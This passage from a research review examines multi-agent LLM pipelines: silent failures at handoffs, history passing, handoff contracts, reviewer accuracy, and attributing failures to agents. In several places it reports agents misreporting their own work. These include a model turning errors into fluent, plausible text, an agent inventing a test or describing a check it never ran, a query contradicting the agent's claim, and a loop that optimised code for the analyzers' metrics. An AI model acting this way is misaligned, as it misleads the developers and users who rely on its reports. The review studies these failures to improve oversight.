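| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request for an action lost | 2.3% |
| Final evidence lost, or deadline missed | 0% |

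When a message doesn't arrive, the next agent has nothing to work with, and the software usually detects the problem. A message that arrives incomplete can go undetected. In one of the forum tasks, the worker's evidence reached the verifier without three required fields, and the verifier accepted it. The team's answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence. Some of the silent failures are therefore correct answers without adequate support, which matter more in an audit than in casual use.

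Silent failures also occur when nobody injects a fault. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) lists a typical case in which an agent returns a response without errors but omits information the user requested. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures were silent, and missing or vague output was the largest group. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 20.7% is far lower partly because they deliberately included faults, such as lost messages, that tend to stop a run visibly.

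*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks working on security-related code. Some began as an omission at one stage of the pipeline and spread to later stages.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant in daily use with about 40 scheduled jobs. People who looked at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu considers the most dangerous cases to be those where the model turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user.

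### A second path to the decision

Zhou and colleagues arranged the agents in three ways. In the sequential topology, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes through a verifier to a final decision agent. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor delegates to the worker and judges what the worker returns. The third topology, called "flat", keeps the sequential path but also sends the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent.

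With a fault in every run, the sequential teams succeeded 3.3% of the time, the hierarchical teams 3.2% and the flat teams 53.0%. Most of the flat teams' lead came from the design of the experiment. Faults at the evidence stage affected only the path through the verifier, so the direct path always carried an undamaged copy. Having the direct path raised the success rate by about 66 points when the final evidence was lost, but changed it by less than one point when the fault came before the two paths separated.

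The extra path also barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the sequential runs and 16.6% of the flat ones in a matched comparison. Because the flat teams had far fewer failures overall, silent ones made up 51.6% of their failures, compared with 18.6% for the sequential teams.

Losing the final evidence can be worse than losing an earlier observation, such as a table that the worker has just requested from a website. These are the success rates of sequential teams on the website administration tasks:

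| Model | Request lost | Observation lost | Final evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0% |

In these tasks the worker calls a tool repeatedly, so it may get another chance to see what it missed. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs, in sequential and hierarchical teams, in which an observation was lost. In 82 of them the worker later received another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. The worker sends its final evidence after it has finished calling the tool. In the 110 matching runs where that evidence was lost, there were no further tool calls, and none of the runs succeeded.

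The order reverses in the forum, software and office tasks. The agents had no later step for obtaining a lost request or observation again, so every matched run that lost one failed. A flat team could still succeed after losing the final evidence on one path, because the work was already complete and a copy was available on the other path.

A team can also recover by checking the evidence and fetching it again if something is missing or inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues combined this with resending lost requests and tested how widespread a fault the teams could recover from. In the sequential teams, the combination rescued all 18 runs when only the first evidence handoff was corrupted, but none when the fault also affected the replacement deliveries. The flat teams still recovered when replacement deliveries were affected, but failed every time the fault reached all the evidence paths. The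 replacement evidence therefore has to come from a fresh observation or an unaffected path.

### Giving agents the earlier messages

Less might be lost at each handoff if agents could read what their predecessors wrote or saw instead of a summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this could help in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds of a game and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

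All six models learned less in the chain than with a single agent. The chain's eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds for four of the models, and after 2.5 to 3 rounds for the other two. The length limit wasn't the main problem, since the designers had fitted the complete rules of every game into 300 characters.

Liu then let each agent read the records of all earlier rounds before writing its note, while the next agent still received only 300 characters. In the games where the chain had lost the most, this recovered 70% of the loss for one of the two strongest models, 82% for the other, and 40% for a weaker model. Telling agents to keep a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made almost no difference.

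With one of the strongest models, a fact that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The chain was much better at preserving conclusions than at reaching new ones. A rule that takes several rounds to work out exists at first only as scattered observations. The writer drops them because they don't seem important yet, and an extra field in a form can't restore them afterward.

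The agents in these games all had the same job, and the games were artificial, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a planner and an executor. Coding agents that take over half-finished work provide a more practical test. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted agents at 181 points in 75 software tasks. A successor then continued from the files alone, or from the files plus the full trace, a free-form summary or structured notes. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps (actions and tool results) for three successor models:

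| Successor receives | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 steps | 42.5%, 49 steps | 34.3%, 175 steps |
| Full trace | 52.5%, 41 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps |
| Summary | 51.4%, 53 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

Every form of history saved the successors a lot of repeated work. The gains in solved tasks were smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma the gains from either kind of notes could be due to chance. The full trace did best throughout. Its first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for notes. Even so, successors with the full trace used 50% to 59% fewer prompt tokens in total than those with only the files, because they had less to rediscover. Structured notes had no consistent advantage over a free-form summary.

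*MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests direct access to earlier messages in larger teams. The study connected seven agents in random one-way networks and let each one read messages from two links back as well as from its immediate predecessors. With Gemma 2, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 79.1% in the most sparsely connected teams, and by less in denser ones. Letting agents read messages from three links back didn't improve the results consistently.

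With the much stronger DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 92.28% to 92.63%, or one more correct answer out of 285, while the input grew by almost 23%. Guan and colleagues also warn that letting agents read more distant messages can spread mistaken reasoning or text from a compromised agent. Anthropic's engineers withheld the generator's traces from their evaluator for a similar reason.

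Longer inputs can also make an agent less accurate. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this cost against the loss at each handoff. Let *ε*(*c*) be the chance that a step fails when the agent's context holds *c* tokens. They define the loss at that step as

*g*(*c*) = −log(1 − *ε*(*c*)),

so that the losses of successive steps add up. A single agent's context grows with every step, and so does its loss. In a team, each agent starts with a short context, but every handoff adds a loss *h*. Splitting the work pays off when the short contexts save more than *h* times the number of handoffs.

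Anchan and Sen measured both drawbacks on a bookkeeping task in which the agents processed one transaction per step. They predicted that a team whose agents handled five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100, but they didn't test fewer than 20, so the predicted crossover point is unconfirmed. The study covers one task and one model. They suggest that a short pipeline can pass everything on, while a long one needs summaries and will lose some information.

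Liu's results suggest a compromise for long pipelines. The software stores the complete record outside the agents' contexts, and whoever writes the next summary works from that record rather than the previous summary. The next agent's input stays short, but the writer has more to read.

### What a handoff contract should contain

These experiments suggest several things that a handoff contract should require, but a program that checks only the format can't verify all of them:

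| The contract requires | A format check can catch | A format check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| For each blocker, the stop status, prerequisite, owner and fallback | An empty field | A sentence elsewhere that calls the blocker a formality |
| The evidence for the result, with its required parts listed | A missing part | Evidence that doesn't support the result |
| The reasoning behind the result and the checks carried out | A missing section | A check that the agent described but never ran |
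| The task, version and time | An outdated or misdirected message | A current message with a wrong result |
| Open questions and a link to the full record | A missing link | An observation that the writer never thought important |

Suppose the shop's privacy officer has to approve the data-export file before customers can download it. Listing "privacy approval" under open questions in the specification doesn't stop the release. The contract should require the planner to give the feature a stop status, state that nobody may switch it on until the privacy officer approves it, and say that the executor may meanwhile build and test it with invented orders. The program that publishes new features could then be set not to run while the stop status is active, so the rule would no longer depend on how an agent reads a sentence.

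KC and Budathoki's structured notes would add the files that changed, the latest test command, any remaining uncertainty and the risk of undoing the changes. The software fills in some fields, including the changed files and the test command, from its own logs. This is safer than asking the agent, which may misreport or invent a test.

Many wrong results fit the required format. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database query that runs without errors but groups the records by the wrong key. In another example, the agent says it excluded trial accounts, but the query it ran included them. The export code could fail similarly. The specification limits each file to the signed-in customer's own orders, but the code might select orders by delivery address, so two customers who live together would find each other's orders in their files. Every field in the handoff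 would be complete, and a test with one customer per address would pass.

To catch such a mistake, the receiving agent or program has to compare the artifact with something outside it. It can rerun the query with two customers at one address, look up an approval in the system that records approvals, or fetch the evidence again from its source. Zhou and colleagues found that fetching evidence again only after a failed check, rather than every time, saved two web requests per fault-free run, or 13% to 15%. However, wrong evidence that passes the first check is then never fetched again.

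## Does the reviewer catch what earlier agents got wrong?

A reviewer that reruns a query or fetches evidence again can catch mistakes that aren't visible in a complete, well-formed handoff. But any reviewer that can change a result or send it back can also make a correct result wrong. Whether the review helps overall depends partly on how good the earlier work was.

### When review pays

Suppose the earlier agents get a share *e* of their results wrong. The review step repairs a share *r* of the wrong results, which leaves *e*(1 − *r*). It also spoils a share *h* of the right ones, which adds (1 − *e*)*h*. The final share of wrong results is

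*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

A reviewer that repairs 40% of wrong results (*r*) and spoils 2% of right ones (*h*) can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the executor is wrong. If the executor is wrong 10% of the time, 6% of all results stay wrong and the reviewer spoils another 1.8%, so the error rate falls to 7.8%. If the executor is wrong only 2% of the time, 1.2% stay wrong and the reviewer spoils almost 2%, so the error rate rises to about 3.2%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second it receives 49 right results for every wrong one.

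Review lowers the error rate only when *e* is greater than *h*/(*r* + *h*), which is about 4.8% for this reviewer. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition from the success rate. When 95% of the earlier work is correct, *r* has to be more than 19 times *h*. At that accuracy, a reviewer that spoils more than one in 19 correct results does net harm even if it repairs every mistake.

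If a team upgrades its executor but keeps the same reviewer, a once-useful review can therefore become a burden. The stronger executor's remaining mistakes may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's errors were deeper.

Accuracy figures alone can understate how many correct answers a review spoils. Reitich reexamined a published test in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 math problems correctly, but had only 183 correct after reviewing its own answers. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review must have spoiled between eight and 17 correct ones.

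If *r* and *h* stay the same, each further round of review moves the error rate closer to *h*/(*r* + *h*), from above or below. Repeated review can therefore keep driving errors toward zero only if it never spoils a right answer (*h* = 0). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this case and argues that external feedback brings a model closer to it by helping identify which answers to leave unchanged.

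### Three reviewers for the same executor

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured both rates for a simple pipeline. The executor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad math problems and got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and the executor revised each rejected solution once. Every reviewer saw the same solutions.

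| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the executor | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The same-model reviewer flagged the most errors, but largely because it rejected so many answers. It fixed 19% of the executor's wrong answers and broke 6% of the right ones. At those rates, it would break more answers than it fixed once the executor was right more than about 76% of the time.

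The harm rate was that low only because the executor usually ignored the reviewer's mistakes. When the reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, the executor kept 15 and changed three to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. Making the executor follow the reviewer more often could therefore make the whole pipeline less accurate, even with the same reviewer.

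This was a small pilot, and the difference in final accuracy between the first two reviewers could be due to chance. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances, which may have made it look more restrained than it was.

### Mistakes that executor and reviewer share

A reviewer can also accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more than chance would predict, especially when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture.

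Suppose the executor and the reviewer would each be wrong on 10% of questions. Both would be wrong on 1% if their errors were independent, and on 10% if their errors overlapped completely, in which case the reviewer would catch nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models judging the same claims. At that correlation, both would be wrong on just over 3% of questions, about three times the rate for independent errors.

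A reviewer that runs on a different model has a better chance of catching errors the writer missed, though the evidence is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh Claude review combined with one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

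Reviewers also differ in strictness. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as judges of coding and research work and found that their wrong verdicts overlapped by only about 16% to 21%. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements, which would raise its harm rate in a pipeline that acted on its verdicts.

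Some evidence favors using the same model to plan and to judge. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), judges generally did best when the planner was the same model. However, the faulty plans came from people, and Song's errors were planted, so neither study shows how well a model finds its own mistakes.

### Writing the tests before the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) used faults that the models had produced themselves. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) wrote ten programs for each task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong results, and left out those with obvious faults. They used at most one program per task, the one whose fault was hardest to expose.

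The same model then wrote tests. A test detected the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The model detected about 14% of the faults when it wrote its tests after the code in the same conversation, and 25% when it wrote them in a fresh session with only the task description. All five models detected more faults in the fresh session, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

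Once the model had the code, it made little use of the description. Tests based on both detected 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarize the code first or check its own tests didn't close the gap. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, which found fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

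The tests based on the description often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the other tests but detected it more frequently. This suggests that the other tests had the wrong expected results. If a program returns 9 where the answer should be 10, a model that has read the code may write a test that expects 9. The test then passes, and the program appears correct. Konstantinou and colleagues consider this explanation likely but did not measure it directly.

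The order of roles can therefore affect quality even with the same model and task, because it can determine whether the tester sees the code. In this experiment, the tests improved because the faulty code was hidden from the model, even though that code already existed. A pipeline could therefore either move the tester ahead of the executor or keep its turn order and give the tester only the specification.

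Even the better tests missed three-quarters of the faults, and the problems were much smaller than most real projects. Since the study included only faulty programs, it can't show how often the tests would have rejected correct ones. A tester who reads only the specification also won't test for anything the specification omits, such as the tax column in the data-export example.

### Adding and removing reviewers

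*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and reran several of the techniques. In one, a coder agent wrote a program, and a reviewer agent using the same model but a separate context criticized it against a rubric.

The pair had a budget of four model calls. The main comparison, "best of four", spent the same budget on four separate programs. An ordinary program discarded those that failed the public tests and chose the one with the fewest problems according to code analyzers. These are the shares of tasks solved on HumanEval+, an older set of programming problems:

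| Model | One attempt | Coder and reviewer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 95.8% | 98.1% |

Compared with one attempt, adding a reviewer helped the weakest model and hurt one of the two strongest, as the formula would predict. The other two changes were within the margin of error. However, the models may have seen these problems in training, and the pattern did not recur on problems from programming contests held after their training ended. The models solved only 22% to 70% of the contest problems in one attempt. That left plenty of room for improvement if the agents could fix the errors, but adding a reviewer made no clear difference.

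Kadam also tested the pair with 13 models on repairs to whole software projects. The reviewer raised the score for seven models and lowered it for six, always by less than four points.

The pair did improve the style of the code, leaving fewer maintainability problems than a single attempt for all four models in the main test, but best of four left even fewer. In 16 comparisons that the selection program had not optimized for, the pair was clearly better than best of four in three and clearly worse in four. The pair often stopped before using its full budget, so the comparison slightly favors best of four. Even so, a developer has reason to try several attempts and a selection program that takes little compute before adding a reviewer agent.

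In the studies Kadam reviews, removing testing from a pipeline called FlowGen increased the density of error-prone patterns in its code about eightfold. Adding roles can also hurt performance. When AutoSafeCoder added a security reviewer and an agent that tests the program with unusual inputs, the number of samples flagged as vulnerable fell from 59 to 44 out of 121, but the share of programming problems solved also fell, from 90.9% to 87.8%.

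More roles can also make the code more complicated. In a comparison of six teams of analysts, coders, testers and debuggers, some produced code 50% to 130% more complex than others without solving more problems. Review can also use most of the tokens, as it did in a version of ChatDev with a reasoning model, where it used 59.4%.

### Reviewers that read and reviewers that check

A reviewer that only reads a result has to judge whether it is plausible, so it can mistake an unusual but correct result for an error. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) examines this problem in speech recognition, where a model corrects a transcript without hearing the recording. The paper recommends reporting how often the corrector breaks a correct transcript, because the overall error rate doesn't show this damage. It also recommends consulting the audio selectively, since checking every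 transcript adds cost.

More text from another model does not replace such evidence. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the model also received supporting material written by another model, it broke 100.

Security studies in Kadam's review generally report better results when reviewers have tools. In one comparison, groups of models combined with code analyzers outperformed a single model by up to 47.3%, while models that only reviewed one another's work outperformed it by 8.9% to 22.3%. But that study didn't check whether the programs still worked. In another, the model reduced reported problems by 42% without the analyzers' findings and by 57% with them. The same analyzers also graded the result, and the repairs introduced new vulnerabilities in 15% to 22% of cases.

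Kadam found a similar weakness in a loop that sent analyzer reports back to the coder. The loop removed more than 60% of the maintainability problems found in single attempts. Yet Claude Opus 5.5, as judge, rated the loop's code less readable and maintainable than the best-of-four programs for all four coding models in the main test, including Opus 5.5 itself. On HumanEval+, Gemma 4 31B's solve rate was 9.9 points lower with the loop than with one attempt, even though every accepted revision had to pass the public tests. The loop optimized the code for what the analyzers could measure, and the public tests were too limited to catch the errors this introduced.

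Anthropic's evaluator, which operates the finished application in a browser, comes closer to checking what a user needs. A pipeline can also require the reviewer to support a rejection with output from the running program before the executor changes anything. For example, a reviewer that suspects the data-export code mixes up customers who share an address would have to attach two such customers' exported files. If the files are correct, the reviewer can drop the objection before the executor rewrites working code.

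## Can a failure be traced to the agent that caused it?

Suppose the data-export feature passes review and goes live, and a customer then downloads a file that includes a housemate's orders. The developer wants to know which agent to change. Whether they can find out from a "traceable" pipeline depends on what "traceable" means.

In its weakest sense, traceability is a complete, ordered record of every input, message, tool call and verdict. In a stronger sense, it links each result to its inputs, so a developer can start from a wrong row in a file, find the database query that produced it, and see which line of the specification the executor was given. In the strongest sense, it is a justified judgment that a particular step caused the failure. Ordinary software can keep the record, and it can keep many of the links if every artifact has an identifier. Judging the cause also requires an argument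 about what would have happened if the suspected step had gone differently.

### What to store at each handoff

Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems for a benchmark called TraceElephant, which they describe in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Their software sits between the agents and the language model and copies every request and response, so the agents' own code stays the same. Applied to the executor's turn in the export example, the stored fields would look like this:

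| Field | Data-export example |
|---|---|
| Step and agent | Step 14, executor |
| Complete input | The request, the specification and any text the system added |
| Configuration | The executor's system prompt and tools |
| Output | The code and the list of changed files |
| Tool log | Each test command, with its arguments, output and status |

An agent's input is easy to leave out of the log, but developers often need it to trace a failure. If the log holds only the executor's code, which selects orders by delivery address, the developer can't tell whether the specification called for that or the executor ignored an instruction. The developer would need to change the planner in the first case and the executor in the second. Who&When, a widely used benchmark from 2025, stores only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of its 184 failures impossible to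 attribute reliably.

They also measured how missing trace data affects automatic diagnosis. A model that read the full trace in one prompt named the exact faulty step in 28% of cases. This fell to 18% without the inputs, and to 16% without the configuration data as well. Accuracy in naming the agent fell less, from 62% to 51%.

### Three candidates for blame

Suppose the full trace of the export feature shows three mistakes. The planner wrote that a delivery address identifies a customer. The executor never used that sentence, because it reused an old search function that happens to match orders by address too. The reviewer tested the code with one customer per address and passed it. The developer now reruns the pipeline several times, correcting one agent's work each time:

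| Corrected work | What happens next | Exported file |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The executor still reuses the old function, and the reviewer runs the same test | Wrong |
| Code | The reviewer passes it | Right |
| Review | The reviewer rejects the code, and the executor rewrites it | Right |

The planner made the earliest mistake, and the reviewer had the last chance to prevent the failure. But the executor made the earliest mistake whose correction would have changed the outcome.

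Each of the three answers follows from a definition that researchers use. Barrak's blame algorithm would pick the planner, because it made the earliest mistake that went unrepaired. Under Who&When's definition, the executor is responsible, because it made the earliest mistake that decided the failure. Chen and colleagues would pick the reviewer, because they don't count a run as lost while an agent responsible for checking can still recover it. A developer who only wants to repair this feature should start with the code, but one who worries about similar mistakes in other features has more reason to change how the reviewer tests.

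Replays can also mislead. Language models don't give the same output every time, so a single successful rerun may be luck. Replays that change one agent's work at a time can also miss both mistakes when two agents err independently. If the planner had left out the tax column too, correcting only the specification or only the code would still produce a wrong file, so neither agent would appear responsible.

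### When nobody has the answer key

Barrak's algorithm needs to know the correct answers, which aren't available in a live pipeline because a team that already had them wouldn't need to run the agents. The pipeline's intermediate artifacts are also harder to grade than multiple-choice answers. Many different specifications could lead to a good export feature, so a planner's specification can differ from the reference without being wrong.

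Knowing the correct final result helps with diagnosis. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an agent that could look through the trace named the right step 30.3% of the time when it had the correct answer or test result, and 26.1% when it didn't. It identified the agent responsible 65.9% of the time with that information and 59.1% without it. But in *MAESTRO*, judge models that had both the team's answer and the correct one still disagreed about what had gone wrong.

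Someone also has to notice that the run failed, and many failures are silent. *CatchBench* (2026) therefore separates three tasks: auditing a system before it runs, predicting failure during a run while keeping false alarms under a set limit, and diagnosing a failure afterward. Many benchmarks test only diagnosis, starting from a run that has already failed. A high score on those benchmarks is not evidence that a method could have stopped the export feature before release.

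### Fourteen types of failure

Classifying failures is easier than finding the step that caused each one, and it can show designers what tends to go wrong. The best-known classification comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven agent frameworks.

Six experts took part. They began by reading traces without fixed categories and grouping the problems they found. Annotators then labeled the same traces independently and refined the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model labeled the larger collection, bringing the total to 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77. The result was 14 failure types in three groups:

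| Group | Share | Failure types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
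| Checking | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares are based on recorded problems, and one run can have several, so they don't show how often each type decided the outcome. The group names also involve some interpretation. Repeated steps count as a design problem, for example, but a stronger model might repeat itself less in the same design.

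Withheld information makes up less than 1% of the total, which seems low given the experiments on lossy handoffs. Annotators may miss much of it because, unlike a repeated step, an omission from a summary shows up only when they compare the summary with what the agent knew.

The taxonomy also depends on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. According to that paper, repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context. Those three types make up about a fifth of the failures in the table.

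### Finding the agent and the step automatically

Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using models to do it, and they usually report two scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as the chance of naming the exact step where the decisive mistake occurred, and agent accuracy as the chance of naming the agent that made it. A method can get the agent right and the step wrong. If the executor took 40 of a run's 50 steps, naming the executor is a fairly safe guess, but the developer still has 40 steps to read.

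Early results on Who&When were poor. With the model that Chen and colleagues also used, methods identified the right agent 51% to 54% of the time and the right step about 13% of the time. The benchmark has 126 short traces, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 longer ones, averaging 51.6.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), one of that year's best methods, works backward through the handoffs. It first keeps every step by the agent that acted last. It then goes to the last other agent to act and keeps the steps that connect to the result through a handoff or through a repeated number, identifier or quotation. It also adds the steps in which other agents supplied instructions or data. A model receives these steps in detail, along with a brief overview of the whole run, and identifies the decisive one.

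With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method identified the responsible agent in 69.6% of the Who&When failures and the step in 46.2%. The same model scored 65.8% and 28.3% when it read the whole trace at once. Across two other models and two benchmarks, showing every step in detail with the same layout lowered step accuracy by two to five points, evidently because the handoffs had helped the models decide what to ignore.

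Luo and colleagues also reran earlier methods under the same conditions. With Claude, their method beat the best of these by only about four traces out of 184, which could be chance. Its lead was more convincing on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 traces that average 156 steps, but its scores there were much lower. It found the exact step 22% to 24% of the time, depending on the model, and came within five steps 33% to 36% of the time. On Who&When, the method also benefited from seeing the correct answers, which Luo and colleagues withheld on LongRCA.

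Rerunning parts of the system can also help. Chen and colleagues let an agent propose likely causes of a failure, restart the run from those points and test what would change. This raised step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Other researchers train small models on labeled failures. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% for the agent and 63.9% for the step on its main test. Duan, Li and colleagues reached even higher scores with the method they present in *RecordRoute* (2026), which compares the wording of steps within a run and learns to rank the faulty one first. The following table shows how much such scores depend on the benchmark:

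| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Agents' own mistakes | Whole trace in one prompt | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | Agents' own mistakes | Tracing handoffs backward | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | Long traces | Tracing handoffs backward | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant | Agents' own mistakes | Replaying suspected steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Agents' own mistakes | Trained ranking of steps | – | 27.1% |
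| Who&When Pro | Planted errors | Trained ranking of steps | 85.1% | 88.5% |

### Why planted errors are easier to find

The last row comes from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its designers made each one by replaying a successful run up to some point and then introducing an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known.

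However, the planted error can look different from the steps around it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that was given one step at a time, so it couldn't compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. It used only each step's written reasoning, and it found the faulty step in every run of one agent system in Who&When Pro and in 95.2% of the runs of another. GPT-4.1 was given whole runs of the first system and found the faulty step in 58.8% of them.

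In that first system, the method of planting errors also left the steps after the faulty one without written reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored nearly 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models' scores fell by at most nine.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. Here each method reads the run turn by turn and has to raise an alarm at the faulty one:

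| Method | 55 natural failures | 108 planted errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one turn | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Classifier on a model's internal states | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, but GPT-4.1 would be much more useful to a developer tracing natural failures. The tasks may explain part of this difference, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work.

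Duan and colleagues' trained method shows a similar drop. On TraceElephant's natural failures, it found 27.1% of the faulty steps, only about three points more than a 14-billion-parameter open model not trained on the benchmark. On planted errors from agent systems it hadn't seen in training, it was right 49.0% of the time overall, slightly less than the 49.4% achieved by always blaming the last step.

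On the shorter Who&When traces, it ranked the faulty step first in 37.5% of cases and in the top three in 77.8%. Because these traces are so short, three steps picked at random would have included the faulty one about 35% of the time.

### When experts disagree

An attribution that a benchmark counts as wrong may still be defensible, because experts can disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced AI engineers marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. In one example, an analyst faults an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to begin.

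In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several valid explanations, and that benchmarks that accept only one step as correct make models look worse than they are. They ask a model for several independent diagnoses and rank the steps by how often each comes up. Combining diagnoses from different companies' models gave better rankings than repeatedly asking any one model.

Their conclusion is plausible, but a single vote can also mean that two tired readers missed something, since each of the longer runs took an expert about half an hour. The experts also had a broader task than finding one decisive step. Chen and colleagues' annotators looked for a single step and agreed fairly well before they discussed their answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 1 is perfect agreement.

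A diagnosis is useful to a developer if it leads to a repair. *AgenTracer* offers some evidence that it can. Feedback from its small trained model improved existing systems, including MetaGPT, by 4.8% to 14.2%. Luo and colleagues did not test whether correcting the steps their method identifies would make the runs succeed.

### Fixed roles and diagnosis

Qian and colleagues expected ChatDev's chain of intermediate solutions to make mistakes easier to find. No study in this section tests that directly by running the same agents both in a role pipeline and in free conversation, then comparing how well someone can diagnose the failures.

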